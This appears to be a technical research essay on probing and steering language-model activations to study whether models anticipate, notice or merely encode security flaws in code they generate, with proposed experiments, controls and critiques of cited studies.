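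Sandoval summarises *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, his paper with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg. A model that writes a vulnerability will often identify it correctly when asked. Sandoval argues that the model registers the risky pattern in its early layers and carries the signal through its middle layers without using it, but that the pressure to produce fluent, well-formatted code overrides the signal at the final layer. Adding a separate steering vector for each type of vulnerability reduced insecure code by up to 74%.

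A signal in an early layer is weak evidence of knowledge. If a probe could separate secure from insecure snippets perfectly at the lowest layer, before any attention, the tokens alone would be enough to tell them apart, as with `gets` and `fgets`, and a lookup table could do the same job. Some papers use "layer 0" for the output of the first full layer, which has already mixed in information from other tokens, but a weighted count of earlier tokens could still explain a high score there. *The Format-Reliability Gap* gives no probe scores or text baselines, so it doesn't rule out that explanation.

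Token identity would also explain why the signal persists through the middle layers. The residual stream is a running sum, so a probe can often still recover the original token many layers later. A better test would use the four session conditions, or the password function and file checker that both call MD5. A probe on the lowest layer can't separate the secure and insecure cases at the tokens they share. The first layer where a probe can separate them would show where the model combines the tokens with their context.

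The steering result doesn't locate the failure at the final layer either. If a researcher adds α times a vector v to the top-layer activation h, the score of candidate token t becomes, apart from rescaling,

u(t) · (h + αv) = u(t) · h + α u(t) · v.

The vector gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty. A vector that favours `?"` over `'"` would reduce SQL injection whether or not the model carried a security signal. In Wendlinger and colleagues' forced-choice test, steering worked best in the middle layers and hardly at all in late ones. The studies may differ because of their models or how they built their vectors, and Sandoval says it is an open question whether the single-layer account holds across architectures.

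### The model's own code and pasted code

Activations depend only on the tokens, not on who wrote them. Comparing activations on code that the model wrote with activations on code that someone pasted in therefore can't test for noticing if the code and everything before it are identical. A difference larger than rounding error means that the researcher has made a mistake, such as dropping a marker from the chat format.

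Comparisons that change the context measure the effect of that context. Code in the user's message follows different markers from code in the model's answer, and the model may treat it as something to review. A reasoning model's own code also follows thousands of tokens of reasoning that a pasted copy lacks. If a probe responds more strongly to the pasted code, the change in context could be the reason.

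Pasting is more useful when the pasted text differs from what the model was about to write. The researcher stops `find_user` at the `=`, where the model gives `'"` a probability of 98%, and pastes in the secure ending instead. In another program, the model is about to write the secure ending and the researcher pastes in the unsafe one. If a probe at the end of the line still gives `find_user` a high score despite its secure ending, part of the probe's signal comes from before the ending was chosen. If the score depends only on the pasted text, the signal comes from reading that text. This second result would rule out anticipation, but it wouldn't separate noticing from encoding.

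Pasting also lets two models read each other's code. Imagine these AUCs for probes at the end of the vulnerable line:

| | Reads code by model A | Reads code by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Model B | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Each model does 0.04 better than the other on its own code. Easier programs can't explain this, since both models read the same programs, and greater overall ability can't either, since each model does better on only one of the two sets. Such an advantage would show that a model is more accurate at reading the kind of code it tends to write, but not that it recognises the code as its own.

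The closest existing data come from models reviewing code, not from their activations. Rahman and colleagues had models choose among six samples from one model, including at least one secure and one insecure working program. A fixed 32-billion-parameter reviewer picked a secure one 74.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% for models reviewing their own samples and 54.0% for random choice. Model size probably explains much of the gap between the reviewers, because the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than chance on its own code. In locating the flaw, however, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the vulnerable statement first in 60% of its own programs, compared with 45% for the larger reviewer. Models may have an advantage in locating flaws in code they wrote, but most of the other models showed the opposite.

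### One study of every position

The existing studies differ too much for their scores to show how a signal develops as a model writes. A single study could vary only the position where activations are read.

The researcher would take coding tasks with tests for both function and security, sample each prompt many times at a temperature above 0, and keep the programs that work. Only tasks that produce both secure and insecure programs allow comparisons within a prompt. Rahman and colleagues found between 68 and 153 such tasks per open model with six samples per task, and taking more samples would reveal more of them. With 150 tasks and 40 working programs from each, the study would have 6,000 programs. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations at every layer of a 200-token program take up about 52 megabytes at two bytes per number. All 6,000 programs would need about 315 gigabytes,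 so the researcher would not have to decide in advance which positions to save.

Every position gets the same label, the result of the security test on the finished program. The researcher trains a separate probe at each position with the same number of examples and the same choice of layers, and keeps all programs from a task on one side of the split. The researcher also marks the operation that needs protection, such as the query in `find_user`, in both secure and insecure programs so that positions line up. They can then report the AUC at 50, 20, 5 and 1 tokens before the decisive token, at the token itself, at the end of the line, at the start of the next statement and at the end of the snippet. For two programs from one prompt, the curve has to start at exactly 0.5.

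When samples from one prompt differ in many places, resampling can help find the decisive token. The researcher cuts a program off at some token, lets the model finish it many times, and records the share of insecure results. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) applied resampling to GPT-3.5 and found single tokens at which the model suddenly went from low to high confidence in a final answer. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) resampled after every step of a model's reasoning and found that activations at those steps contain a lot of information about how likely later behaviours are.

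For code, the share of insecure results at each cut is also the best target for a test of anticipation, since it measures how far the outcome is already settled. With 20 continuations per cut, each estimate has a standard error of up to 0.11. Resampling at the start of each of the 24 non-blank lines in `find_user` would take 480 continuations. Doing this for 200 programs of that length would take 96,000 short continuations, which is feasible for a small model.

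The hypotheses then make different predictions:

| Comparison | The model anticipates the flaw | The model notices the flaw | The model only encodes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decisive token, probe against a classifier that sees the same text | Probe does better | No difference | No difference |
| Before the decisive token, writer's activations against another model's | Writer's do better | No difference | No difference |
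| End of the line, probe against a classifier that sees the same text | No prediction | Probe does better | No difference |
| Harmless line that resembles the flaw | No prediction | Low score | High score |
| Same flaw in a form absent from training | No prediction | High score | Low score |
| Opposite version pasted in after the `=` | Score leans towards the version the model was about to write | Score depends on whether the pasted version is safe | Score depends on the pasted tokens |

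A model could both anticipate and notice a flaw, so the first two columns don't exclude each other. With 150 tasks, small gains over the baseline will be hard to distinguish from zero, so the researcher should decide beforehand how large a gain would count as more than "no difference".

For the row on unfamiliar forms, a probe trained only on concatenation could be tested on f-strings or on another programming language. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) reports a related result on the misuse of cryptographic functions. It subtracts the activations of insecure programs from those of matched secure ones, and finds that the differences cluster strongly by type of misuse. This suggests that much of each difference is specific to the particular repair. But the differences also share a component, and one direction per model made generated code safer across programming languages and types of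 misuse. A direction tied to the tokens of a single repair would be unlikely to do that. However, this result concerns steering, and a direction that steers a model toward secure code won't necessarily be active when the model has chosen insecure code.

### Probing during generation

Sternfeld and colleagues propose a more specific test of their idea that models settle a program's structure early and small details late. If they are right, probes that read activations during generation should recover the signal for weak defaults that prompt-end probes miss, while the signal for input-handling flaws should stay about the same. No one appears to have published this test as of October 2026. The closest work is *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*. Its probes read each new token, but they were trained on complete snippets, and the paper uses them to trigger corrections, not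 to compare positions.

The prediction needs revising before it can test anything. Once the model has written a short key length, a probe can detect that number, so the score for weak defaults will rise whatever the explanation. Input-handling scores will also rise, because their average at the end of the prompt was only 0.753 and a probe should do much better once the guard is either present or missing in the code. The two groups can behave differently only before the model writes the decisive part.

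A signal immediately before the call isn't informative either, because a top-layer probe can read the model's next-token scores there. The useful measurement is how far ahead of the call the signal appears. If it rose 20 or 50 tokens earlier, by more than the preceding text explains, the detail would have been fixed inside the model before the model was about to write it.

The code so far can also reveal an input-handling flaw early. In one of Sternfeld and colleagues' C++ tasks, the program must list the contents of a folder that the user names. The secure answer starts by creating a pipe and a new process, then passes the folder name to `ls` as a separate argument. After a small change to the prompt, the answer starts with a different construct and pastes the folder name into a shell command. The programs differ from their first line, so a classifier could already predict the flaw from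 that line. We could learn little from an increase in the probe's score unless the text baseline had stayed flat.

To help explain why prompt-end probes do badly on weak defaults, a researcher could also train a probe on the activations at all prompt tokens, with learned pooling, and compare it with the probe that reads only the last token. If the wider probe recovers the signal and a classifier trained on the prompt's words doesn't, the information was already present at other tokens. If the wider probe fails but probes partway through the function succeed, the model probably does the relevant computation later. If probes fail at every position before the choice, the information could be absent or in a form they can't read.

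Resampling continuations at a temperature above 0 could test part of the idea without a probe. For input-handling flaws, the share of insecure continuations should be close to 0 or 1 by the end of the prompt or soon after it. For weak defaults, the share should stay between those extremes until the model reaches the call. If it approaches 0 or 1 equally early for both types, the difference between 0.753 and 0.674 must come from something else, such as how easily a probe can detect each type.

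With only nine flaws per group, the 95% intervals around the two averages are about ±0.04, so an input-handling score that appears to stay the same could have risen modestly. Probing the same flaws at every position would help, because differences between flaws would then cancel out.

### Changing activations at each position

In Yan and Yao's tests, the attention heads with the best probe scores were rarely the ones with the most influence, so the study needs an intervention at each position as well. One option is to remove the part of an activation that varies along the probe's direction:

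h′ = h − ((h − m) · v) v,

where v is the direction scaled to length 1 and m is the average activation at that position. Every program then has the same value along v, and the rest of the activation stays as it was. The opposite test adds a multiple of v.

An experiment at the end of the prompt should measure the share of working programs that are insecure across many samples. Esakkiraja and colleagues ran a good control for this kind of experiment. They used a direction taken from activations before generation to steer whether a model called a tool. A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the choices. A security experiment should include a direction from an unrelated task, a random direction, and one that separates working code from broken code, because a general improvement in quality could also lower the number of vulnerabilities.

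Just before the decisive token, the researcher can directly measure the change in log p(`'"`) − log p(`?"`). Middle layers are more informative here than the top layer, where any vector that favours the right token will change this difference.

Testing whether the model uses a signal *after* the flaw is harder, because it has already written the code. But if `find_user` builds the query in one statement and runs it in another, the model can still insert a check on `username` in between. The researcher would remove the direction from the activations on the unsafe line and see whether the model becomes less likely to start the next line with `if`. If it does, and removing a random direction has no such effect, the model was probably using the signal. The same experiment on a harmless concatenation should change little.

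The edit has to be made below the final layer. Later tokens attend to the states that enter each layer, so changing the final layer's output at one token affects only the prediction of the next token. Steering at the final layer, where Sandoval places the failure, can therefore change what the model writes next, but it can't show whether the model would have used a signal about code it had already written.

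A well-placed edit may have no effect even when the model noticed the flaw. The tokens `+` and `username` are still in the text, so the model can attend to them at later tokens and detect the flaw again. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* finds that the features that encode a model's future behaviour differ from those researchers usually steer with. The direction that best predicts insecure code may therefore be the wrong one to remove. A researcher who sees no effect should repeat the experiment with the average difference between activations for secure and insecure code, and with edits to the whole unsafe expression instead of one token.
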